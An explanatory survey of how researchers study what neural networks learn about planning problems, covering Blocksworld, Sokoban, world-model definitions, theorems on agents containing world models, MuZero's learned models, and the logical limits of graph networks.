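# What neural networks learn about the planning problems they are trained to solve, and how researchers find out

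## Planning problems, the networks trained on them, and what there is to learn

A planning problem asks for a sequence of actions that leads from a given starting situation to a goal. Examples include pushing crates into place in a warehouse, delivering parcels, and unscrambling a Rubik's cube. Computers traditionally solve these problems with a planner, a program that takes in the problem's rules and searches through sequences of actions until it finds one that works. A neural network is instead a long calculation containing many adjustable numbers, often millions or billions. Training gradually changes those numbers until the calculation produces good moves, without anyone having to write in the rules or a search method.

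After training, the network may represent the rules, the distance to the goal, or a plan. It may also have picked up habits that happened to work on the training problems but fail elsewhere. Researchers often cannot tell which from its moves alone, so they combine tests of behaviour with interpretability (the study of the calculations inside a network) and with theory about what a given kind of network can compute.

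The question matters more now that networks plan well. Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025) generated 360 new tasks of eight types from the 2023 International Planning Competition for *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 245 without tools. The strongest conventional planner in the comparison solved 234, and the much older GPT-3.5 solved none. When they replaced every name in the tasks with a random string, Gemini 3.1 Pro still solved 231, so familiar words explain little of its success.

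### Three blocks on a table

Slaney and Thiébaux write in *Blocks World* that Blocksworld has little practical significance but has been by far the most frequent example in the planning literature since the 1960s. In Blocksworld, a robot arm rearranges blocks on a table, one at a time. In one problem with three blocks, A and B stand on the table, C sits on A, and the goal is a tower with A on B and B on C.

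A state is the set of facts true at one moment. The starting state here has six: on(C, A), on-table(A), on-table(B), clear(B), clear(C) and arm-empty. A block is clear when nothing sits on it and the arm is not holding it. Three blocks allow sixteen possible facts, and any fact not in the set is false. The goal is also a set of facts, on(A, B) and on(B, C), and any state that contains both satisfies it.

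The arm has four kinds of action: pick up a block from the table, put one down on the table, stack one on another, and unstack one from another. Each has preconditions, which must be true before the arm can act, and effects, which are the facts the action makes true or false. In the encoding that *Text2World* (2025) reproduces, unstacking C from A has the preconditions on(C, A), clear(C) and arm-empty. Its effects add holding(C) and clear(A) and delete the three preconditions. *ACPBench* (Kokel, Katz and colleagues, 2024) gives the general form. An action *a* is legal in state *s* if pre(*a*) ⊆ *s*, and the next state is (*s* \ del(*a*)) ∪ add(*a*), which is the current state without the facts the action deletes and with the facts it adds. A plan is a sequence of actions that ends in a goal state, with each action legal in the state where it is taken.

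The shortest plan for the three blocks has six actions.

| Action | Facts true afterwards | Legal next actions | Steps left |
|---|---|---|---|
| (start) | on(C, A), on-table(A), on-table(B), clear(B), clear(C), arm-empty | unstack C from A; pick up B | 6 |
| unstack C from A | holding(C), on-table(A), on-table(B), clear(A), clear(B) | put down C; stack C on A; stack C on B | 5 |
| put down C | on-table(A), on-table(B), on-table(C), clear(A), clear(B), clear(C), arm-empty | pick up A; pick up B; pick up C | 4 |
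| pick up B | holding(B), on-table(A), on-table(C), clear(A), clear(C) | put down B; stack B on A; stack B on C | 3 |
| stack B on C | on(B, C), on-table(A), on-table(C), clear(A), clear(B), arm-empty | pick up A; unstack B from C | 2 |
| pick up A | holding(A), on(B, C), on-table(C), clear(B) | put down A; stack A on B | 1 |
| stack A on B | on(A, B), on(B, C), on-table(C), clear(A), arm-empty | (goal reached) | 0 |

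Picking up B at the start and stacking it on C buries A under both blocks, and the arm then needs eight more actions to finish. Picking up B first is legal, and it looks sensible because the goal requires B on C.

The problem in the table is an instance, which consists of particular objects, a starting state and a goal. All Blocksworld instances share a domain, which consists of the kinds of fact and the four action rules. Researchers usually write both in the Planning Domain Definition Language (PDDL), with one file for the domain and another for the instance.

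### Other puzzles, and why some are hard

In Sokoban a player walks around a grid of walls and pushes boxes onto storage squares. The player can push only one box at a time and cannot pull, so a box pushed into a corner stays there, and one bad push can make a level unsolvable. This can't happen in Blocksworld, because the arm can undo any move.

*Sokoban is PSPACE-complete* (Culberson, 1997) shows that deciding whether a Sokoban level can be solved is one of the hardest problems in the class PSPACE, because every other problem in the class can be translated into it. PSPACE contains the yes-or-no problems that a computer can settle using memory that grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size, however long it takes. The proof builds Sokoban levels that imitate a computer with limited memory. Boxes in side-chambers store the symbols in its memory, and one-way passages force the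 player along the route that matches the computer's next step, since any other route strands a box for good. The level has a solution exactly when the computer halts and accepts its input. A fast method for every Sokoban level would therefore give a fast method for every problem in PSPACE, and nobody has found one. The theorem concerns levels of unlimited size, so a network that plays well on an 8×8 board does not contradict it.

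The 2×2×2 Rubik's cube consists of eight corner pieces and has about 3.7 million positions, few enough for a computer to list them all with their exact distances from the solved cube. Mazes are easier still, because a program that searches outward from the entrance one square at a time finds the shortest path in time proportional to the number of squares. In routing problems, the task is to plan how vehicles will carry goods to their destinations. In a simple one, a truck must take a package from Paris to a customer in London, and the plan is to load, drive and unload. Routing becomes difficult when many packages share a few vehicles or when the total route must be as short as possible.

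Sudoku is a constraint puzzle rather than a planning problem in the strict sense. The solver must fill a grid so that every row, column and box contains each digit once, and the order of filling does not affect the answer. It belongs with the other problems because a network can solve it one cell at a time, with the partly filled grid as the state and writing a digit as the action. Checking a finished grid is quick, but nobody knows a quick way to solve grids of arbitrary size.

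### Policies, value functions and networks

A policy is a rule that picks an action in each state. A general policy does so for every instance of a domain, whatever the number of objects. *Learning General Optimal Policies with Graph Neural Networks* (Ståhlberg, Bonet and Geffner, 2021) gives a small example that solves every Blocksworld instance where the goal is to clear one block *x*. If the arm is empty and *n* blocks sit above *x*, the policy picks any action that lowers *n*. If the arm is holding a block, the policy puts it somewhere that does not raise *n*.

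A value function instead gives each state a number, here the number of steps left to the goal. For clearing *x* with an empty arm, the exact value is 2*n* − 1, because each of the *n* blocks above it must be unstacked and then put away, except that the last one need not be put away. If the arm starts out holding a block, the value is 2*n*. A value function also gives a policy, which is to take the legal action that leads to the state with the lowest value. In the three-block problem, unstacking C leads to a state with value 5, and picking up B leads to one with value 7.

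A network can compute a policy, a value function or both. Its weights are the numbers that training adjusts and that stay fixed afterwards. Its activations are the intermediate numbers it computes for each input. Most of the research studies three families of network.

A graph network keeps a list of numbers for each object and updates the lists in rounds. In the version that Ståhlberg and colleagues trained, each list has 32 numbers. In each round, every true fact sends a message to the objects it mentions, so on(C, A) affects the numbers for both C and A. The network combines the messages sent to each object and uses the result to update that object's list. It receives the goal as extra facts of a separate type. After 30 rounds, it combines all the lists into one value. Because the same weights are used for every object, a network trained on problems with nine blocks can run on problems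 with seventeen.

Recurrent convolutional networks suit boards because a convolution updates the numbers at each square from those at neighbouring squares, using the same weights everywhere. A recurrent network carries activations forward from one moment to the next. The main example is the Deep Repeated ConvLSTM (DRC) network. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) studies one that plays Sokoban. The network has three layers, each with 32 numbers for every square of the board, and runs three rounds of computation before each move.

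Transformers, the networks behind language models, read a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. They keep a list of activations for each token and repeatedly update it with information from other tokens. They then output a probability for each possible next token.

The training also comes in three main kinds. In the first, the network imitates a planner. Ståhlberg and colleagues ran an exact search program from many sampled states, recorded the true number of steps left at each state along the resulting plans, and trained the network to reproduce those numbers. In the second, reinforcement learning, the network gets no example solutions. It acts and receives rewards for progress, and training makes rewarded behaviour more likely. The DRC network of Bush and colleagues went through 250 million moves of Sokoban this way. The third kind trains a transformer to predict the next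 token of a plan written out as text. Emami, Qiang and Graf (2026) did this with a nine-billion-parameter language model in *A Close Look At World Model Recovery in Supervised Fine-Tuned LLM Planners*, using texts that give the goal, the starting state and then the actions. If a planner wrote the texts, this is imitation too, but most of these texts give no state after the first, so the model has to work out any information it needs about where the blocks are by the fourth action.

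### Separate things to learn

A network that solves planning problems could have learned any of the following.

- The current state, for example that C is on A.
- Which actions are legal in it. At the start of the three-block problem, two are legal out of eighteen conceivable ones.
- What each action does: that unstacking C makes A clear.
- Symmetries, meaning changes that leave the problem essentially the same. Renaming the blocks throughout is one, and so is mirroring a Sokoban level.
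- The distance to the goal.
- The goal itself, as something that can differ between instances.
- Future moves. In Sokoban this could be, for each square, the direction in which a box will next leave it.
- A search procedure, which generates possible continuations, compares them and drops the bad ones.

Some of this can come from the network's design rather than from training. The graph network above receives no names for its blocks, so it could hardly depend on them. Researchers look for the rest with probes and interventions. Probes are small classifiers that predict a property from the network's activations. In an intervention, researchers change the activations or weights and check whether the network's behaviour changes accordingly. "World model" is a common name for the state together with the effects of actions, though its formal criteria vary.

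There is some evidence that a network can learn some of these items without learning others. Kokel and colleagues pointed out that an agent which reaches a goal need not be able to plan, and split planning into seven skills with separate questions for each. The skills include judging which actions are legal, predicting their effects, judging whether a fact can ever become true (reachability), and recognising landmarks, which are facts that must be true at some point in every plan. (In the three-block problem clear(A) is a landmark, since the arm cannot lift A with C on top of it.) Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *What We Talk About When We Talk About LLM Planning*, put 1,040 questions from a harder version of the test to eleven open-weight language models. A statistical model with two abilities, both needed for a correct answer, fitted the results better than a model with one. Larger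 language models and longer written reasoning improved the ability associated with legality and effects, but did almost nothing for the one associated with reachability and landmarks. Questions about legal actions drew on both abilities, so the skills do not divide perfectly between the two. The largest models had 27 billion parameters, so the pattern may not hold for the strongest current systems.

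The three-block problem shows how much a network could leave out. The following policy makes all six moves correctly while consulting only five of the sixteen facts. If the arm holds C, the policy puts it down; if it holds B, the policy stacks it on C; if it holds A, the policy stacks it on B. If the arm is empty and A is covered, the policy unstacks C from A. If the arm is empty and A is clear, it picks up B if B is on the table, and otherwise picks up A. The policy never reads the goal or measures distance, and it doesn't predict the effects of its moves, since the next state arrives as the next input. It also doesn't indicate whether picking up B was legal at the start. If B started on A with C beside them, the policy would call for unstacking C from A, which is impossible.

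Training on many different instances should eliminate a policy that crude. It need not produce search or an estimate of the distance to the goal, however, because taking every tower apart and then building the goal from the bottom up solves any Blocksworld problem. Corrêa and colleagues found that Gemini models often adopt this strategy in their written reasoning. It happens to give the shortest plan on the three-block problem, but if B were already on C and A on the table, the strategy would take six actions where two are enough. Other methods find shorter plans and are still fast. In *Linear time near-optimal planning in the blocks world*, Slaney and Thiébaux analysed methods whose running time grows only in proportion to the number of blocks. Their programs handled ten thousand blocks in a second, and the plans were on average well under twice the shortest length. Even near-optimal plans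 in Blocksworld are therefore weak evidence that a network is searching.

A network trained only on shortest plans may also fail to learn which moves are legal, because its training data doesn't include the other moves it could have made. Emami and colleagues found that models trained this way reached the goal in at least 99% of test problems, but ranked every legal next action above every illegal one in fewer than 10% of them.

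## What counts as a learned model or plan, and whether good performance requires one

Emami and colleagues' language models had trouble with legal moves. Whether they had still learned a "world model" depends on what the term means, and people use it loosely. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) lists several things called world models, including predictive models of an environment, video generators, learned simulators, and systems that predict observations and actions together.

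### A criterion for representing the state

Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025), in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?*, proposed a definition that experimenters can check against a network's activations. Their main example is a robot vacuum cleaner that sees a living room through a camera. Its network turns each image into signals for the motors. It could do this with a jumble of visual cues, or it could work out where the robot is on a floor plan and steer from there. If it uses the floor plan, its calculation factors through a simplified state, and that simplified state is the world model. The definition has these parts:

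| Symbol | In the robot vacuum |
|---|---|
| W | the real living room, with the robot in it |
| α: W → X | the camera, which turns the room into an image |
| f₁: X → Z | the early part of the network, from image to activations |
| f₂: Z → Y | the rest of the network, from activations to motor signals |
| φ₁: W → M | the simplification of the room to a position on a floor plan |
| g: Z → M | a probe that reads the position from the activations |
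| h: Y → A | a summary of the motor signals as a movement |
| φ₂: M → A | a rule that gives the movement from the position alone |

Two equations connect them. For every state *w* of the room, g(f₁(α(*w*))) = φ₁(*w*), which means reading the position from the activations gives the same answer as measuring it in the room. For activations *z*, h(f₂(*z*)) = φ₂(g(*z*)), which means the position is enough to predict how the robot will move. In practice, both equations need to hold only approximately.

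The maps g and φ₁ also have to be simple. Usually g is linear, and a person should be able to describe φ₁. Without this limit, every network would qualify, because g could be any calculation and M could be its output.

Even a simple map can give a trivial result. If the robot's input already contained its coordinates, finding them in the activations would not show what training did. Li and colleagues therefore call a model *learned* only if no equally simple map recovers M directly from the input. They call it *emergent* only if no simple map recovers M from the output either, since a network trained to report its position has to represent it.

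A model is *causal* if the equation for the robot's movement holds. This needs its own test because a probe with thousands of activations to choose from may find a feature that the rest of the network ignores. Li and colleagues give the example of a network that predicts the next character in Amazon reviews and has a neuron that tracks whether the review is favourable. The network wrote negative text when researchers fixed that neuron at zero and positive text when they fixed it at one. The neuron is a causal model of only one aspect of the output, because it does not determine the next character. Finally, a *local* model works only for some states of the world. Li and colleagues suspect that local models are the most anyone will find in a general-purpose system.

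These conditions rule out some findings as evidence of a learned model. The graph network of Ståhlberg and colleagues receives on(C, A) as an input, so reading that fact back from its activations would not show a learned model. The network is trained to predict the number of steps left, so finding the distance to the goal inside it would not show an emergent model. The language model of Emami and colleagues is a better candidate for having learned a model, because its texts rarely state where the blocks are after the start.

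The definition covers only the state, so a network could meet it by representing the position of every block without being able to predict what a move would do. Li and colleagues left prediction for later work. They also reject accuracy as proof of a model, unlike researchers who test for a world model by checking which move sequences a network treats as valid. A program could predict every tic-tac-toe board perfectly by looking up move sequences in a table, but it seems unhelpful to say that the table models the game. A network can also have a partial model. For example, a well-studied network trained on the board game Othello represents the board but also relies on brittle rules of thumb.

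### A criterion for planning

In reinforcement learning, planning before a move has usually meant searching with an explicit model. MuZero, a game-playing program from DeepMind, has a separate network that predicts what follows from each action, and it searches through those predictions before it moves. A DRC network has no such component. To ask whether one could plan anyway, Bush and colleagues defined a plan as a sequence of possible future actions and set three conditions for calling an agent a planner:

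1. It forms plans.
2. It evaluates them by predicting their consequences.
3. The plans influence how it acts.

This definition requires only that the agent predict consequences by some method, whereas the older ones require an identifiable model, so it can be applied to an ordinary network. The policy for clearing a block *x* in Blocksworld does not meet this definition because it never forms a sequence of actions.

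The second condition, evaluation, is the hardest to check. Bush and colleagues count an agent avoiding or improving bad plans as evidence of it. But a network might drop a route because it has learned that a pattern of walls and boxes usually ends badly, without predicting what would happen on that route. Whether to call this prediction or a good habit is partly a matter of taste. The third condition is easier to check, because researchers can change the plan inside the network and see whether the moves change, as Bush and colleagues did in Sokoban.

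### Always go right

Suppose a robot is in a corridor of five squares, numbered 1 to 5 from left to right. It can try to move left or right. Each attempt moves it one square with probability *p* and otherwise leaves it where it is, and trying to move into an end wall does nothing. If the goal is to reach square 5, the best possible policy is to always go right. A network could follow this policy by giving the same output for every input. It would then perform optimally without a plan or any representation of the robot's position.

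The policy is also optimal for every *p* above zero, so someone who saw only the network's moves could not tell whether a press works nine times in ten or one time in a hundred.

The corridor is a problem for a well-known argument that competence requires a model. Roger Conant and Ross Ashby's "good regulator" theorem of 1970 is supposed to show that anything able to control a system must be a model of it. Richens, Abel and colleagues point out in *General agents contain world models* (2025) that the theorem actually shows, under strong assumptions, that the controller's policy must be deterministic. Conant and Ashby then treat the policy itself as the model. By that standard, "always go right" would count as a model of the corridor.

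### What success at many goals reveals

Richens and colleagues proved a stronger result about agents that succeed at many goals. They assumed that the environment has finitely many states, at least two actions and fixed transition probabilities, and that every state can be reached from every other. They also assumed that the agent sees the full state and always makes the same choice given the same history and goal.

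A goal consists of sub-goals such as "eventually reach square 3" or "be on square 4 at the next step". The agent may have to complete several in order, and a goal can offer a choice between sequences. The depth *n* is the number of sub-goals in the longest sequence. An agent with failure rate δ must achieve every goal up to depth *n* with at least (1 − δ) times the highest probability any agent could achieve.

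Let P be the probability that a given action in a given state leads to a given next state. The agent's choices then determine an estimate P̂ with

|P̂ − P| ≤ √[ 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ].

The corridor example shows how to get the estimate. Suppose *p* is 0.7 and the robot starts on square 1. It will make ten attempts to move right from square 3, walking back whenever necessary, with no time limit. It can meet its goal in either of two ways: press left now and then succeed in at most *k* of the ten attempts, or press right now and then succeed in more than *k*. The first press serves only to show which option the agent has chosen.

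| *k* | Chance of at most *k* successes | Chance of more than *k* | Best first press |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.15 | 0.85 | right |
| 6 | 0.35 | 0.65 | right |
| 7 | 0.62 | 0.38 | left |
| 8 | 0.85 | 0.15 | left |

An optimal agent switches at *k* = 7, which gives an estimate of 7/10 for *p*. The switch alone implies that *p* is between about 0.65 and 0.74. A worse agent, with δ = 0.5, could switch anywhere from *k* = 6 to *k* = 8. A goal with ten attempts has depth 21, and at that depth the theorem guarantees that the estimate from an optimal agent is within about 0.145 of *p*. With a thousand attempts, the error bound falls to about 0.015.

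In Blocksworld every action has only one possible outcome, so P is 0 or 1 and the error is zero even for a poor agent. A single attempt is enough, because one side of the bet cannot succeed and any agent with δ below 1 must take the other. The theorem does not cover Sokoban, because the player cannot undo some pushes, so some states cannot be reached from others.

The result does not apply to agents that pursue only goals for the very next step. Such an agent only has to pick the action most likely to produce the desired state, however small that likelihood is. Moving right is the best way from square 3 to square 4 whether *p* is 0.7 or 0.01. In their general proof, Richens and colleagues consider an environment where all actions have the same effects. Every choice is then optimal, so an optimal policy for next-step goals is compatible with any value of P.

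More time does not necessarily help. Suppose the robot must be able to reach whichever of the five squares someone names. Going towards the target is optimal for every *p*, so the policy reveals which way each button moves the robot but not the value of *p*. The planning networks described so far have goals much closer to this than to bets on repeated attempts. The DRC network always has to put boxes on targets, and the graph networks receive a final arrangement of blocks. The theorem therefore does not show that either kind of network contains a full model of its domain.

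*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) removed some of the assumptions. The result still holds for agents that choose partly at random, provided δ is below one half, and for agents that cannot see the whole state. For deterministic agents in fully visible environments, the result needs only goals that offer a choice between two sequences.

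Cifuentes also observed that the test goals require little skill after the first move. With no time limit, the robot can wander at random and will eventually make its ten attempts, so it only has to judge the odds at the start. An agent that passes has information about the environment but hardly needs to plan. The result might not hold if there were a time limit.

Richens and colleagues tried the method on random environments with 20 states and 5 actions. For goals of depth 50, the average error in the recovered probabilities fell from 0.157 to 0.034 as the agents' training experience grew from 500 to 10,000 steps, even though the agents failed completely at some goals, which breaks the theorem's assumption. However, these agents learned an explicit model and planned with it, so the experiment doesn't show how well the method would work on a network without one.

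Recovering a model from an agent's behaviour also doesn't show where the model is inside the network. The policy depends on the activations, so the information must be in the network somewhere, but it could be spread across the weights in a form that no simple probe could decode. The method builds its estimate from many separate choices under different goals, whereas Li and colleagues' definition requires a simple map from the activations on a single input. An agent could therefore satisfy the theorem but not that definition. Richens and colleagues also state that they have not shown that the agent uses the model to plan.

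### Models that are only right about value

A network can also contain an explicit model that supports good choices and is wrong about the environment. In reinforcement learning, the value of a state is the total reward an agent can expect from there on, with later rewards counting for less. A Bellman update improves an estimate *v* of these values by looking one step ahead:

new value of *s* = expected [ reward + γ · *v*(next state) ],

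where γ, a number below 1, discounts the future. Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2020), in *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, call two models value equivalent, for a chosen set of policies and a chosen set of functions *v*, if both models give the same update for every policy and function in those sets.

If the only policy in the corridor is "always go right", a model in which pressing left carries the robot straight to the goal is value equivalent to the real corridor, because the policy never presses left. Similarly, if the corridor has a lamp that flickers at random and the functions *v* ignore it, a model can get the lamp wrong every time without changing any update. The idea is attractive because, as *Proper Value Equivalence* (2021) points out, ordinary model learning ignores how the model will be used and may spend effort on irrelevant detail.

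Adding policies and functions leaves less room for error. If the rewards are known, two policies (always left and always right) and five functions, none of them a weighted sum of the others, are enough to identify the corridor's true probabilities. Grimm and colleagues proved this in general, then tested value equivalence in practice on three small tasks: moving between four rooms, catching a falling object, and balancing a pole on a cart. They limited the models' capacity so that none could capture everything. Models trained for value equivalence led to better policies than models trained to predict the next state, especially under the tightest limits.

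They interpret MuZero as a large-scale case. MuZero encodes the current position as a list of numbers, called a latent state, and its dynamics network predicts the next latent state and the reward for each action. Training compares the predicted rewards, values and move choices with what happened and with the search results, but never compares the latent state with the next board.

He, Moerland and colleagues (2023), in *What model does MuZero learn?*, measured how well MuZero's learned model predicts value. They trained 20 or 30 agents on each of three tasks, which were pole balancing, a lunar landing game and the Atari game Breakout. Predictions were almost exact over short horizons but got worse with every further step, even for the agent's own policy. The errors were larger for sequences of actions that the agent rarely took.

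The false shortcut in the corridor suggests why this matters for search. It does no harm if the agent never considers pressing left, but it is ruinous to an agent that explores both directions. When He and colleagues made the search treat all actions evenly, it failed completely in the landing game and Breakout, and in pole balancing it did much worse than the same search with the true rules. Normally a policy network steers MuZero's search towards moves the agent already favours, for which the model is most accurate, so the model and the policy are reliable only when used together.

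In *Demystifying MuZero Planning*, Guei, Ju and colleagues (2024) trained MuZero on Go, Gomoku and three Atari games with an added decoder, a network that redraws the board or screen from the latent state. The redrawn boards were still good after a few predicted moves but blurred after twenty. The Atari screens were worse, and in Breakout the ball was often missing. Play remained strong because the search made up for many of the errors, although very large searches weakened play.

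However, the decoder was part of the training, which encouraged the latent states to contain the board. The board representation is therefore not emergent by the standards of Li and colleagues, and the clear Go boards are poor evidence about what an ordinary MuZero learns.

None of this contradicts Richens and colleagues, because their theorem assumes success at a wide range of goals, while each MuZero agent trains on one, either winning or scoring points. Grimm and colleagues reach a compatible conclusion, that the more policies and value functions a model has to work for, the more closely it must match the environment's true dynamics.

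### When training should favour a shared representation

Zhang, Chen and Chen (2025), in *When do Neural Networks Learn World Models?*, asked when a network would learn to recover a hidden state. The network receives data *x* generated by hidden variables *z*, which are like the board position when only a list of moves is given. They count a representation as a world model if it recovers *z* up to a simple transformation, such as a linear one.

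Good performance cannot show whether a network has learned a model or plan, because many representations fit the same data perfectly. Zhang and colleagues therefore assume that networks tend to learn simple solutions. They treat every variable as a set of bits, coded as +1 or −1, and write each function as a sum of products of its inputs. The degree of a function is the number of inputs in its longest product, and the complexity of a solution with several stages is the sum of its stages' degrees.

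For a single task, going straight from the data to the answer never requires a higher total degree than recovering *z* first. With many tasks, the network learns the representation only once, and each task may then require a lower degree. If *z* has *d* bits, sharing the representation lowers the total degree once the reductions across tasks add up to more than *d*². With ten hidden bits and a reduction of two degrees per task, that takes 51 tasks.

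A simpler shared representation need not be the true *z*. To prove that it is, Zhang and colleagues also assume that the tasks tend to have low degree, and their result depends on the network's architecture. They show which solution is simplest, but training may produce a different one. Their tasks are also fixed questions about the data, whereas planning involves decisions that change the next state. Still, the argument gives some reason to think that a network trained on thousands of different Blocksworld goals is more likely to track the blocks than one that always builds the same tower, at least if it has to infer their positions from a list of moves. A network that receives the current positions as input has no hidden state to recover.

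## Logical limits on what graph networks can learn about a domain

A network can learn only what its design allows it to compute, however well training goes. Logic describes much of what graph networks can compute, so researchers can sometimes predict, before training one, which features of a planning problem it will miss. Ståhlberg and colleagues made such predictions for their graph network and tested them on eleven planning tasks.

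### How information travels between objects

Suppose block C sits on B, and B sits on A. The network starts with a list of numbers for each block, half of them zeros and half random, so the lists contain no information about the tower. Each kind of fact has a small sub-network that takes the lists for the objects in a fact and produces one message for each object.

In the first round, clear(C) sends C a message, and C's list can record that nothing is on C. In the second round, on(C, B) combines the updated list for C with the list for B, and B's list can record that one block sits above it. After the third round, A's list can record that two blocks sit above it. Information crosses one fact per round, so a network with 30 rounds cannot count the blocks in a 100-block tower.

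Some objects, such as a room full of balls, appear in many facts and receive many messages at once. The network merges the messages by adding them up or by keeping roughly the largest number in each position. Both methods work for any number of messages in any order.

The network stores a list of numbers for each object, but not for each pair of objects. It can record that a robot is full or that a square is dirty, but it has no obvious place to record information it has computed about a particular robot and a particular square together.

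### Two variables and three

A graph is a set of nodes joined by edges. Here the nodes are objects, and each edge is a fact that relates two of them. In *The Logical Expressiveness of Graph Neural Networks*, Barceló, Kostylev and colleagues (2020) asked which yes-or-no properties of a node such networks can compute. Their answer uses first-order logic, which builds statements out of facts with "and", "or", "not", "there is" and "for all". One part of this logic, called C2, allows only two variables, *x* and *y*, but adds counting phrases such as "there are at least three *y*".

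Two variables go further than one might expect, because a formula can reuse them. In Blocksworld, the formula

∃y [ on(y, x) ∧ ∃x ( on(x, y) ∧ clear(x) ) ]

is true of block *x* when exactly two blocks sit above it. The symbol ∃ means "there is" and ∧ means "and". The inner part reuses the letter *x* for the top block, since by then the formula has no more need of the bottom one. Adding further layers covers a tower of any fixed height, and each layer corresponds to one round of messages.

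Now suppose several robots move around a building and each has its own map, so that can-move(r, x, y) means robot *r* can go from *x* to *y*. Robot *r* can get from *x* to a dirty square in two moves if

∃y [ can-move(r, x, y) ∧ ∃x ( can-move(r, y, x) ∧ dirty(x) ) ].

This formula also reuses *x*, but it has to keep *r* because the same robot must make both moves, so it needs three variables. If all the robots shared one map, the formula could drop *r* and two would be enough. The network has a corresponding difficulty because the list for square *x* would have to record a separate distance for every robot, and the list has a fixed length while the number of robots can grow.

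Barceló and colleagues proved two theorems, which Ståhlberg and colleagues restate, as do later logicians. If messages pass only along edges, a network can compute a first-order property exactly when the property is definable in the part of C2 where each "there is" picks out a neighbour of an object already under discussion. If every node also receives a summary of the whole graph in each round, called a global readout, networks can compute every property definable in C2. Whether they could compute anything more remained open.

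### The exact cost of clearing a block

The task of clearing one block *x* in Blocksworld shows what the theory predicts. Written as a sum of yes-or-no features, its value function (2*k* − 1 when *k* blocks sit above *x* and the arm is empty) is

V* = [ *x* is covered and the arm is holding a block ] + Σₖ (2k − 1) · [ exactly *k* blocks sit above *x* ],

where each square bracket equals 1 if the statement inside it is true and 0 otherwise, and *k* runs from 1 up to the height of the tallest tower. With A on *x*, B on A and C on B, the formula gives five actions:

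| Action | Blocks above *x* | Arm | V* |
|---|---|---|---|
| (start) | 3 | empty | 5 |
| unstack C from B | 2 | holding C | 4 |
| put down C | 2 | empty | 3 |
| unstack B from A | 1 | holding B | 2 |
| put down B | 1 | empty | 1 |
| unstack A from *x* | 0 | holding A | 0 |

The arm is still holding A at the end, but no further action is needed because *x* is no longer covered. Every bracket is a C2 formula. For *k* = 2, for example, it is the tower formula above, applied to whichever block the goal names. A graph network with enough rounds should therefore be able to learn this function exactly.

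### Eleven tasks and a check on the cause

Ståhlberg and colleagues chose tasks in which an exact value function of this kind seemed likely to exist, so the goals were simple and usually a single fact, such as having one block clear, one block on another, one ball moved or one package delivered. They trained five networks per task on small instances, kept the one that did best on a validation set, and tested it on larger instances. In Visitall, where a robot must reach a target square, the training problems had at most 102 objects and the test problems had up to 326.

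The policy followed the predicted values without search or randomness. Networks that merged messages by keeping the largest numbers solved all 306 test problems, 300 of them with the shortest possible plan. The plans averaged under five actions, but those for putting one block on another averaged nearly fourteen, and one bad choice anywhere would have spoiled the result.

All six misses were in Rovers, the only task that needed three variables according to the analysis. In Rovers, one of several vehicles has to collect a soil sample and send the results to a lander. The shortest plan depends on which suitable vehicle is closest, and each vehicle has its own map.

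By themselves, six misses in one domain are weak evidence about the cause. Rovers also has more kinds of facts than any other domain in the set, and the network still found the shortest plan in 20 of its 26 test problems. Ståhlberg and colleagues therefore built a much simpler domain called Vacuum, in which robots have to clean one dirty spot, and made 20 test problems for each of three versions:

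| Version | Solved with a shortest plan |
|---|---|
| Any number of robots, each with its own map | 1 of 20 |
| At most five robots, each with its own map | 4 of 20 |
| Several robots sharing one map | 20 of 20 |

Sharing the map removes both the third variable and the failures, even though there are still several robots. This is much better evidence than the Rovers results that the missing feature caused the failures.

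Networks that merged messages by adding them found shortest plans for only 242 of the 306 problems, solved 28 more with longer plans, and left 36 unsolved. Ståhlberg and colleagues could not explain this shortfall with the logical theory, though they mention earlier work suggesting that merging by taking the largest value instead suits shortest-path problems.

### Do the learned features match the formulas?

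A network that chooses perfectly might compute the quantities in the hand-written formula, or something else that gives the same choices. To find out which, Ståhlberg and colleagues took the numbers the trained network computes after combining all the objects' lists, and fitted a linear function (in effect a linear probe) that predicts the hand-written features from them. A low error means the features are easy to recover from those numbers.

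| Task | Features | Error, training | Error, test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear a block | 2 | 0.12 | 0.16 |
| Move one ball | 5 | 0.04 | 0.11 |
| Put *x* on *y* | 6 | 0.88 | 0.96 |
| Put *x* on *y*, two features summed | 5 | 0.17 | 0.23 |
| Deliver one package | 4 | 0.71 | 1.13 |
| Deliver one package, two features summed | 3 | 0.30 | 0.48 |
| Visit one square | 1 | 0.06 | 1.91 |

For putting *x* on *y*, the hand-written formula counts the blocks above *x* and the blocks above *y* separately. The fit was poor for the separate counts and much better for their total. This makes sense because each block in the way adds two actions whichever tower it is in, so training did not require the network to keep the counts apart. In Transport, a delivery task, the two features were the package's distance from its destination when it is waiting at a location and its distance when it is in a truck. Only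 one applies at a time, so their sum is the distance the package still has to go.

Finding the total is less impressive than it may seem, because the numbers used for the fit included the network's own output, the predicted value. If that value is right, the total can be calculated from it and two yes-or-no features by rearranging the formula. A quantity so close to what the network was trained to output is hardly emergent by the standard of Li and colleagues.

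Visitall has only one feature, the distance to the target square, which is also the value. The network's error in predicting this distance was tiny on the training grids but almost two steps on the larger test grids. It still found the shortest path in all twelve tests because its predictions were in the right order, and a policy that moves to the lowest value uses only the order.

A network can therefore play perfectly using features that a person would find hard to recognise. A researcher who looked only for separate block counts would have found a poor match and might have concluded that the network ignored the towers. Someone who judged the Visitall network by its distance errors would have expected it to take wrong turns. Here researchers had formulas in advance and could use them to decide what else to look for, but most domains have no such formulas.

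### How exact the link with logic is

Hauke and Wałęga (2025), in *Aggregate-Combine-Readout GNNs Are More Expressive Than Logic C2*, answered the open question about C2 by proving that networks with a global readout can compute first-order properties that no C2 formula defines. Their example is whether a graph's edges rank all its nodes from first to last. Their network gives each node the number 10ⁿ, where *n* is the number of edges pointing to it, and then adds up the numbers of the nodes those edges come from. In a ranking, the sum for each node is a number written as *n* ones, and the global readout checks that every sum has this form and that no two nodes have the same *n*. A single C2 formula can count only up to some fixed number, so it fails on long enough rankings.

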